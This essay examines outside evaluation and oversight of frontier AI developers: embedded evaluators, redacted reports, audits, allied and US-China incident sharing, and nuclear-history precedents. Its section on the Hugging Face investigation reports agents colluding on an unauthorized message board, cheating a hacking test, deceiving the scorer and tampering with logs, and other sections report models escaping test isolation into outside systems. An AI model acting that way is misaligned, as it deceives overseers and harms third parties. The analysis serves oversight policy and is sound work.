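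Apollo also can't publish what it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring program for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also discourages employees from mentioning a problem that only they and their managers know about.

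The amount of material matters as much as the kind. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their overseers during internal use. Suppose a model has carried out a million tasks and made such an attempt in one of every 10,000. An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen records has only about a 10% chance of finding an attempt, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Evaluators therefore need software to search the records and the freedom to choose where to look. METR may come closest to this at OpenAI, where it will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

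### What redactions leave for readers

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. They show how much a redaction can remove from a report even when the evaluator had extensive access. Anthropic says this work began well before its September pledge and is separate from the embedded program. Its staff had given METR interviews, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and estimates of how fast its models were improving.

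METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up.

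His second reason is fair, since a safety report that helped everyone develop AI faster would partly defeat its purpose. However, the withheld evidence would have let readers judge whether METR was right, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Without it, readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of following its argument.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. But it publicly disagrees with the company about its early warning threshold, which it says the models had plausibly already crossed. METR might have found this harder to write if it had needed approval to publish.

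Money can also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire presents a similar problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

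Nonprofits with other sources of income are in a stronger position. Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. But even a well-funded evaluator still needs developers to invite it back. In negotiations that autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open, according to CNA.

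An evaluator that knows several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for accessing public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord of September 29 agreed to a different kind of outside check, an independent audit of their internal controls. The audit is one of four layers of control listed in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Internal controls track what models do in training and in use. An internal team makes sure those controls work and fixes problems. An external auditor then checks the controls, and a committee of independent board members reads the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

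Such an auditor might check that an alarm goes off when an agent tries to reach the internet, but not what the agent could do once it got there. Both matter, and the auditor's approval could easily give the impression that both had been checked. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding."

On December 3, the companies told administration officials that they would each form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim for the board committee to meet by then, CNA reports. An auditor may therefore start work a month before its client has adopted those standards.

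OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that Altman's September promise was much stronger and that OpenAI did not mention that promise in November. In early December, Transluce was about to begin at OpenAI, and METR had been inside Anthropic for less than two months. Nobody could yet say whether embedding had uncovered anything a developer would otherwise have missed.

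### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. This was the closest thing to a test of confidential outside investigation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own.

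They examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly separate test environment, had found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents developed a universal method of cheating on their hacking test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

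Six days gave the three investigators very little time. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If all three had read for eight hours a day, at 30 seconds a message, they would have read about 17,000 messages, or about a quarter. They presumably used software to pick out the important ones.

OpenAI could redact the report, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. This is a much better result than METR got from Anthropic in November. One likely reason is that a description of an attack reveals less about how to train a model than an account of faster research does.

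The choice of dates also limited the investigation. The figure of 1,200 agents covers July 7 to 13, which OpenAI defined as the period of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues looked at events from June 26 onward. Neither the count nor the report would include any similar behavior that happened before June 26 or in other training and testing.

OpenAI had already given its own account in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the investigators started work a week before the talk. The programmer Simon Willison compared the accounts and found that OpenAI's written report mostly repeated the talk, while the outside report added many details, most importantly the number of agents involved (Willison, 2026). By his comparison, the outside account was fuller than OpenAI's but didn't conflict with it. The added detail is still a strong argument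 for giving outsiders access, because an attack by a swarm of agents is a different problem from an attack by a few.

According to METR, a thorough investigation would require investigators to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally also remove parts of the training data and see how the behavior changed. That could mean retraining a model, which OpenAI would have to pay for and which would take far longer than six days.

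The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony by law, so it does not need an airline's permission to investigate an accident. Manufacturers and airlines provide specialists who help it gather facts, but the board writes its analysis without them. The law also requires it to keep some material confidential. For example, it cannot release cockpit recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. An equivalent body for AI could withhold a developer's methods under similar fixed rules, and the developer would not decide what readers may see or which period the investigators may study.

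### Tests that reached real networks

Outside testing can cause accidents. OpenAI disclosed further incidents, unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, in which its models reached the public internet during tests by other organizations. In one, UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In another, a contractor called Irregular meant to isolate its capture-the-flag exercises from the internet, but the isolation failed.

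Anthropic disclosed similar failures with worse results. Tom's Guide reports that the company's Claude models reached the internet from hacking tests that should have been offline, then got into the real systems of outside organizations.

The danger comes from losing two protections at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the barrier around a test has a gap in one run out of 100, and that a model's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to use such a gap. If the model tries to use every gap, one run in 10,000 ends in a break-in. With the safeguards switched off, one run in 100 does, or about five in 500. Testers who need a model without safeguards therefore need a better barrier than they would for an ordinary product.

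Access agreements could require the developer to try to escape the tester's environment with a harmless program before sending a model without safeguards. They could also let both sides monitor network traffic during the test and give either side the right to stop it. They should specify who warns the victim if something gets out, because a contractor and a developer might otherwise each wait for the other to do it. None of these terms would reveal the test questions or the model's weights.

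### One government in several roles

A contractor that makes such a mistake may lose its client. A government tester's situation is different because other parts of the government also deal with the developer. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered a new federal website built around an AI chatbot, according to Crowell & Moring. The government is therefore a customer for the kind of product CAISI tests.

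The federal government also investigates AI developers. The FTC opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026 and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, Baker Botts reports. A developer deciding whether to show CAISI a frightening test result has to consider whether Ferguson's staff might see it, since CAISI has announced nothing that rules this out.

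Developers might respond by giving CAISI only what they must. To encourage them to share more, the government could separate collection from punishment, as it did with pilots' reports, and forbid CAISI to pass on results for enforcement unless there is an immediate danger or evidence of a crime. Companies would still be subject to the law, because the FTC could demand the same facts from them directly.

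The opposite risk is that a government goes easy on companies it wants to succeed. CAISI says its agreements are meant to help it understand "the state of international AI competition" as well as to improve products. An office with that aim might be reluctant to publish a bad result about an American model, especially if a Chinese competitor had just released a good one. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but CAISI doesn't list its evaluations, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

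A much smaller disclosure would help. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to list which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. CAISI could do the same for each evaluation after the model's release. Congress could then see whether a company had denied its testers access to anything, without the disclosure revealing the test questions or scores.

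### Testing without the developer's consent

A government can evaluate an open-weight model without any of these agreements. CAISI did this in September 2025, when it published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models.

CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also compared how much the models cost to use and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

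When CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight models, DeepSeek could not limit the number of runs, choose the version, see the questions or ask for redactions. Testers can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards to see what a hostile user could do with it. Other researchers can run similar tests and compare their results. With most closed models, they can run such tests only after release and with the safeguards on. The public can therefore check CAISI's tests of a Chinese rival's models far more easily than its tests of unreleased American ones.

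Such checks are valuable because CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was not neutral. The administration's AI plan had instructed CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority. Even if CAISI ran each test properly, the choice of tests could have favored the American models. DeepSeek's engineers might have pointed out a fault in the setup, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models, but a developer that has not agreed to a test has little chance to comment before the results are published.

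A government testing a model without the developer's consent also has to wait until the weights are public, and by then nobody can recall them. CAISI could not learn from the weights how DeepSeek trained the model, whether the model misbehaved during training, what DeepSeek's own staff were using it for, or anything about the next model, which DeepSeek was presumably already training.

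## Deciding which allies to admit

Allies can usually share secrets more easily than rivals can. They recognize each other's security clearances and have procedures for storing each other's classified papers. An ally that leaks one secret also risks losing access to many others. Allies may also have skills that their partners lack. UK AISI, for instance, has run comparable hacking tests for years.

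Companies in allied countries compete with each other. A French official who sees test results for an unreleased American model learns something that Mistral, a French developer, would want to know. Allies' laws also differ, and each ally admitted adds another place where secrets could leak.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each member of an exchange has a 2% chance each year of leaking a set of secret test questions. The chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two members and 18% with ten. If a leak would do 100 units of harm, admitting the tenth member adds about 1.7 units of expected harm, so that member should contribute at least 1.7 units of benefit. An incident notice is much less sensitive once the flaw it describes has been fixed. If leaking one would do only 5 units of harm, the tenth member adds less than 0.1 units. It could therefore be worth sending an ally incident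 notices without sharing the test questions.

### Britain's exclusion from American nuclear secrets

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two governments promised not to pass information about the project to anyone else without each other's consent. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed privately that full cooperation would continue after the war.

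The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended most of the wartime nuclear exchange with Britain. It made it a crime to give nuclear weapons information to any other country, including Britain. The wartime agreements were so secret that most of Congress did not know about them. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill later that he would have written the law differently if he had known. When officials hide an exchange from their own legislature, it can easily pass a law that ends the exchange without knowing it exists.

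Congress also had reason to worry about leaks. While it was debating the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the wartime project who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Talks on restoring cooperation failed in 1950, after Klaus Fuchs, another physicist from the British team, confessed to spying.

Britain still built nuclear weapons after the United States cut it off, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, Congress allowed the exchange of weapon design information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. A congressional committee explained that such an ally needed its own laboratories, factories and test site. In practice, that meant Britain, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

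Requiring an ally to have made progress on its own nuclear weapons limited what the US gave away, because Britain could already make them, and meant that Britain had something to offer in return. But it also rewarded an ally for building a bomb. Similarly, if an AI exchange admitted only countries with a frontier developer, allies would have another reason to pay for one. Requiring a capable testing institute would be better, since an institute can contribute without adding another frontier developer.

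The agreement also bars each country from passing the other's classified information to a third country, unless the country that supplied it either consents and could lawfully have shared it directly, or has said that it already shared it. Britain therefore could not freely use what it learned from the Americans to help France, which was building its own bomb.

### American hints to France

France eventually got help from the Americans. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, described this in "The Covert French Connection", a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy* based on interviews with former officials. US law still barred officials from giving France weapon designs, so according to Ullman, American specialists in the 1970s listened to their French counterparts' plans and told them whether they were on the right track, a practice called negative guidance. Records declassified since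 the article appeared confirm that the Nixon administration secretly helped France with missiles and nuclear safety and discussed giving more help.

Negative guidance can transfer a lot of knowledge in few words. If a laboratory has eight possible designs and only one works, three honest yes-or-no answers can identify it. If each design takes a year to test, those answers could save up to seven years. Pierre Billaud, a French weapons physicist, later wrote that a British official, William Cook, gave France this kind of help in 1967 by confirming that one of several French ideas for a hydrogen bomb was correct. France tested a hydrogen bomb the following year.

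Giving yes-or-no answers about another party's work suits allies better than rivals, because the party asking has to describe its work first and then trust the answer. A false "no" could send it in the wrong direction for years. Even an ally that relies on such answers depends on the motives of whoever gives them. The declassified records suggest that Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to keep the French hoping for more so that they would be less inclined to unite Europe against the US.

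For AI, negative guidance could work well for containment. An allied developer might describe three ways of isolating a test machine, and an American specialist might reply that agents have already escaped from the second. Negative guidance would be much riskier for training methods, where a "no" could save a competitor months of expensive experiments. The specialists would therefore need a fixed list of topics and a limit on the number of questions. They should also decline whole topics in advance, because refusing to answer only when a guess was correct would reveal the answer.

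### Why allied testers got different results

The international network of government AI institutes has run at least three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Institutes that conducted it | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Second, presented in February 2025 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, copying and jailbreaks |
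| Third, published in 2026 | The same nine | Unnamed open-weight and closed models | Fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, and hacking |

The exercises were mainly about testing methods, and the institutes learned most from their disagreements. In the first exercise, the same model scored 96.4% on the mathematics test when the American team ran it and 89.9% when the Singaporean team did. The three teams shared their code and logs and found they had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final number. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

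On the reading test, the American score was 82.7%, Singapore's 77.5% and Britain's 73.3%. The scores differed because the Americans had spent more time refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake. If the three governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80%, only the American testers would have restricted this one.

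Law and culture added to the differences in the second exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since January 2016, 50 years after the end of the year T. S. Eliot died. British copyright lasts 20 years longer, so the same answer could be harmless in Canada but help someone break the law in Britain.

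An AI judge did not reliably settle such questions. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the model began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

The third exercise tested agents, and the testers caused some of the failures. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for one hacking task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of these attempts might have failed anyway, but a government that received only the scores could easily have concluded that the models were less capable than they were.

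Making the answers more random clearly hurt one model's hacking performance but hardly affected the other's. Doubling how much text each agent could generate made almost no difference, though Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

The institutes could find these faults because little of the material was secret. The models named in the first two exercises were already public, and so were most of the questions in all three. The exercises therefore show that allies can make their methods comparable, but not that they would share logs from a secret test of an unreleased model. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what evaluators should share as an unresolved question. After the network met again in Seoul that summer, UK AISI summarized a Canadian proposal to be open about a test's purpose and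 method but to withhold jailbreak details and questions about weapons and hacking.

The US is not among the nine participants listed for the second and third exercises, although the third used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted. The US is still a member of the network, but India and China are not. The network has therefore made the most progress in comparing results among countries that mostly do not control the leading models.

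### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had additional safeguards and was available to the public. The order also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In response, the company switched off both models for every customer.

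Export rules normally apply to goods and technology that leave a country, but US law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. The controls on Anthropic's models were the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a license even to transfer the models within the US.

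The government gave few reasons. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which essentially meant asking it to read a program's code and fix the flaws. The company said other public models could do the same. Britain had relevant evidence, because UK AISI was one of several organizations that had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

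According to Anthropic, the order made no exception for allied testers. It is not publicly clear whether UK AISI lost access or whether US officials consulted it. But an order barring all foreign nationals would, on its face, exclude people the developer had already trusted to look for the problem.

On June 26 the US government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5, allowing "trusted" US organizations to use it (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. In return, the company had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

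The interruption lasted only 18 days, but allies cannot assume that the next one will be as short. The suspension also affected other developers. Ghaffary and Eastland report that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. An allied institute may therefore need permission from both the developer and the US government.

Allies could reduce this risk by negotiating standing licenses for named testers that would stay valid during an emergency suspension unless the US government specifically withdrew them. There is a precedent in defense trade. Since 2024, the US has let approved organizations in Britain and Australia receive many military items without individual licenses, though it keeps a list of exceptions.

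A license would not settle every conflict between allied laws. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. If a US order barred foreigners from using that model, the developer might be unable to obey both.

### Australia's 84-day wait for a warning

The day after Anthropic switched off its models, Australian officials had no particular reason to think an American model was a danger to their systems. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. The Australian government was not told until September 10, 84 days later.

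Australia is a US treaty ally and a longstanding intelligence partner. It also belongs to the testing network, and its specialists had helped run the hacking part of the third exercise. Despite these ties, Australia received no prompt warning of a break-in. The network's first guidance covers how to choose, run and report tests, so it would not have helped Australia learn of one.

The 84 days include any time that passed before OpenAI realized what its agent had done. A useful rule would so need two time limits, one for checking an agent's records and another for warning the victim after a discovery. European data protection law sets only the second kind of limit, giving organizations 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities after they become aware of it. A company that rarely checks its records could meet that kind of deadline and still warn its victims months late.

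Governments should choose who gets warnings based on who could be harmed, even if they share secret tests with only one or two capable allies. Australia, for example, would probably fail a test like the one Congress set in 1958 because it has no frontier AI developer, but it could still be a victim, as could any country connected to the internet.

### What allies may ask about talks with a rival

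The US and China agreed to set up their incident channel about two weeks after Australia learned of the break-in. An Australian official might reasonably ask whether China would now hear about such an event before Australia.

Allies had similar worries in 1973, when the US and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war. Some European governments feared that the two powers were settling Europe's security without them. Kissinger had secretly asked a British Foreign Office official, Thomas Brimelow, to help draft the text. This gave Britain influence but left other allies to discover that they had been trusted less. The agreement stated that it did not affect either side's obligations to its allies.

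An AI channel could include a similar clause, but allies would need more than a general assurance. They could reasonably ask for:

- a list of the subjects the two rivals may discuss,
- a promise that nobody will pass on the allies' own information without permission,
- a time limit for forwarding any warning about a danger to them.

Allies have a weaker claim to see the messages exchanged with the rival. A rival would probably say much less if it expected ten other governments to read every word. It might also suspect that the allies would use its accident reports to help their own developers. Telling allies what kinds of subjects come up, but not what the rival said about them, would protect much of the channel's value.

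Information that allies contribute is harder to handle. Suppose UK AISI finds a flaw in an unreleased American model and tells CAISI. US officials want to warn China because Chinese models may have the same flaw. But the finding belongs partly to Britain, and its details may reveal the developer's secrets, so the US would need Britain and the developer to agree. Asking them could take longer than fixing the flaw. It would be safer to settle in advance which facts officials may release in an emergency.

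### Rules on passing information on

Intelligence services usually follow the third-party rule, under which the recipient of a secret must ask the service that supplied it before sharing it further. The supplier can also mark a document with the countries allowed to read it. Some reports have a tear line. The secret version is above the line, and below it is a less sensitive version that the recipient may pass on.

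An AI warning could also be divided by a line, with the details to keep secret above it and the details to share below. Suppose China tells the US that Chinese AI agents escaped from a test by using a flaw in a widely used program, and asks the US to keep the notice secret. British hospitals use the same program. The part above the line could name the developer and explain what the agents did. The part below could name the program, list signs of an attack and give a temporary fix. The US could send that second part to Britain at once, and British officials would not need to know that the warning came from China.

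The hardest cases involve knowledge that comes from several sources. If British testers had already found the flaw, they should be free to discuss it, but China might suspect that the US had told them. UK AISI could protect itself by giving a neutral body a dated fingerprint of its findings, using the same technique that identifies a file in an enclave test. Producing the original file later would show that it knew about the flaw before the notice arrived. This works only for findings that the testers wrote down at the time.

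A government's earlier promises can also conflict with a new agreement. In 1944 the British let Hans von Halban, a physicist who had brought French research to Britain, visit his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris. Halban told him something about the wartime nuclear work. The British felt they had obligations to their French colleagues, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, considered the visit a breach of the Quebec Agreement. Before joining an AI exchange, each government should therefore disclose any existing agreement that requires it to share findings with others.

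Courts can also override a government's promise of secrecy. In 2010 a British court ordered the release of a short summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo Bay detainee. The British government had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing. Parliament later restricted such disclosures, which also made it harder for people to get evidence of official wrongdoing. Someone harmed by an AI agent could one day ask a court to release a warning their government had received about it.

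Rules on onward sharing are difficult to enforce because a supplier may never find out that a recipient has broken them. The supplier can give each ally a slightly different version of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. This works poorly for test questions, since changing the wording can change the score, and not at all for an idea that someone passes on in conversation. The supplier's main protection is its ability to stop sharing, but if it does so too readily, it may cut off an ally that needs the next warning.

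## Keeping the exchange apart from politics

Governments often stop an exchange with a rival for unrelated reasons, such as a tariff dispute, a spy scandal or a politician's visit to Taiwan. They may also threaten to stop it to win concessions on another matter, a tactic diplomats call linkage.

No exchange between governments can be free of politics, but its designers can limit the damage that a quarrel elsewhere does to it. Separation has five parts:

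- a narrow written remit, which lists what the specialists may discuss and gives them grounds to refuse when somebody raises chip exports,
- technical staff who keep their posts when ministers change,
- a promise not to link the exchange to trade or sanctions,
- agreed silence about content, so that each side can announce a meeting but cannot use what it heard there to embarrass the other,
- a rule for continuing in a crisis, which names the parts that go on whatever else happens.

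The last is probably the hardest to keep, because an angry government wants to show it, and canceling a meeting is an easy way to do so.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists ran an exchange that was staffed by technical people and got little publicity, but had little political protection. Danny Stillman, a former head of the intelligence division at Los Alamos, made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999, touring weapons institutes and talking at length with Chinese designers. From the mid-1990s, the two countries' laboratories also worked together on verifying arms control agreements and protecting nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding such material and keeping count of it.

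The Chinese specialists also asked for PALs, the coded locks for nuclear weapons. The US withheld them, in Ding's view because the scientists did not yet trust each other enough. In 1998 the two sides had still not finished a glossary of nuclear terms, so they were far from discussing the inside of a warhead.

The exchange ended in 1999, after a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox investigated China's acquisition of American technology. In the public version of its report, released that May, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. It said China gathered information through contacts with American scientists, as well as through espionage and published work.

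It is hard to say how much secret information leaked through the exchange itself. In their own assessment in April 1999, American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons program, but they could not determine how much each source had contributed. Stanford scholars later criticized the Cox report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. None of this shows that the exchange was harmless. But if an independent body had kept a record of what the scientists were allowed to discuss and what they did discuss, their defenders could have cited it.

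The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was also a cause. American aircraft hit the embassy on May 7, less than three weeks before the report's release, killing three people. The US called it a mistake, and China broke off military contacts and arms control talks. Either the report or the bombing might have stopped the laboratories' work on its own. The scandal also made later exchanges harder, because Congress passed a law that year restricting contacts between the two countries' armed forces in a dozen areas, including nuclear operations.

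Cooperation resumed in a limited form twelve years later, in January 2011, when the two governments agreed during President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington to set up a nuclear security center near Beijing. The center opened in 2016 and trains people to protect nuclear material from theft. China paid for the buildings and the US supplied equipment. The work was useful but left out warheads and the locks that Chinese specialists had asked about. Competition between the governments later derailed official talks even on nuclear security.

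### A naval agreement that lasted and talks that did not

The US and the Soviet Union had a channel that survived much worse relations. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft followed each other closely, pretended to attack, and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships at a safe distance when shadowing each other's, to stop simulating attacks on them, and to use agreed signals. If ships collided, the navies would exchange information through naval officers posted to each other's capitals as attachés. The two navies would also meet every year to go over what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built or where they sailed.

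By the end of 1983, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. The American and Soviet navies still held the annual review of their agreement in 1984. The 1985 review was delayed after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but it went ahead. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist, called the agreement "a quiet success" that year and credited it partly to the navies' professional interest and the lack of publicity. The agreement did not end dangerous behavior. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

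China and the US signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, modeled partly on the US-Soviet one, but it fared worse. On August 5, 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, left Taiwan, China canceled meetings under the agreement, as well as talks between military commanders and between defense policy officials. In the same announcement, it suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance, and the return of illegal immigrants.

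The two cases differed in more than the quality of the relationship. The 1972 agreement gave captains rules that they used at sea all year, while the 1998 agreement set up only meetings, so canceling one looked like a small loss. The US and China adopted detailed rules for encounters in 2014, but not as a binding treaty.

The Soviet and American navies also endangered each other in similar ways, so both would have lost if the rules had lapsed. Most American and Chinese encounters happen near China, which would like American ships and aircraft to stay away. If China thinks a little danger discourages them, it may see talks to make the encounters safer as a favor to the United States. China also announced all eight measures together as a response to one visit, which made it awkward to reverse any of them separately.

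These are only two cases, and the Soviet Union might have behaved as China did if a Speaker of the US House had visited a place it cared about as much as China cares about Taiwan. But what a government would lose by stopping the exchange deserves the most weight, because it explains why a government would keep a channel open even when it was furious with the other side.

The maritime talks took 20 months to restart after China canceled them. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so having a telephone line did not help. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume military contacts, and the maritime talks restarted in April 2024.

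They have since recovered. The two militaries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, and agreed on an agenda for their 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). That week, Xi praised the results of cooperation on drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, two of the areas China had suspended in 2022. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said cooperation could deepen "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity," which leaves China room to suspend it again.

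An AI incident notice could resemble the naval rules more than the canceled talks if each country's agents can damage the other's networks. Workshops on testing methods are more like the talks China canceled, because neither side would suffer much in the first month without them. Putting the two in separate agreements would let a government suspend the workshops and keep sending the notices. Similarly, in 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

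### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024, were political. Foreign policy officials led both delegations. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

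Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments afterwards set up a Board of Trade. AI came up again in the trade negotiations in September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the dialogue.

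By September 21, Bessent had told an American broadcaster that the two sides had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington began two days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of the visit the governments had announced both the dialogue and the channel, with the next round to follow in November. Officials had therefore done at least some of the work before their leaders met.

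In the November 10 speech that raised the prospect of exchanging testing practices, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He also discussed tariff cuts, farm purchases and market access, according to The Straits Times. Two days later, a *China Daily* editorial accused the US of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. The editorial favored dialogue, but it shows how easily discussion of AI cooperation gets mixed with trade disputes.

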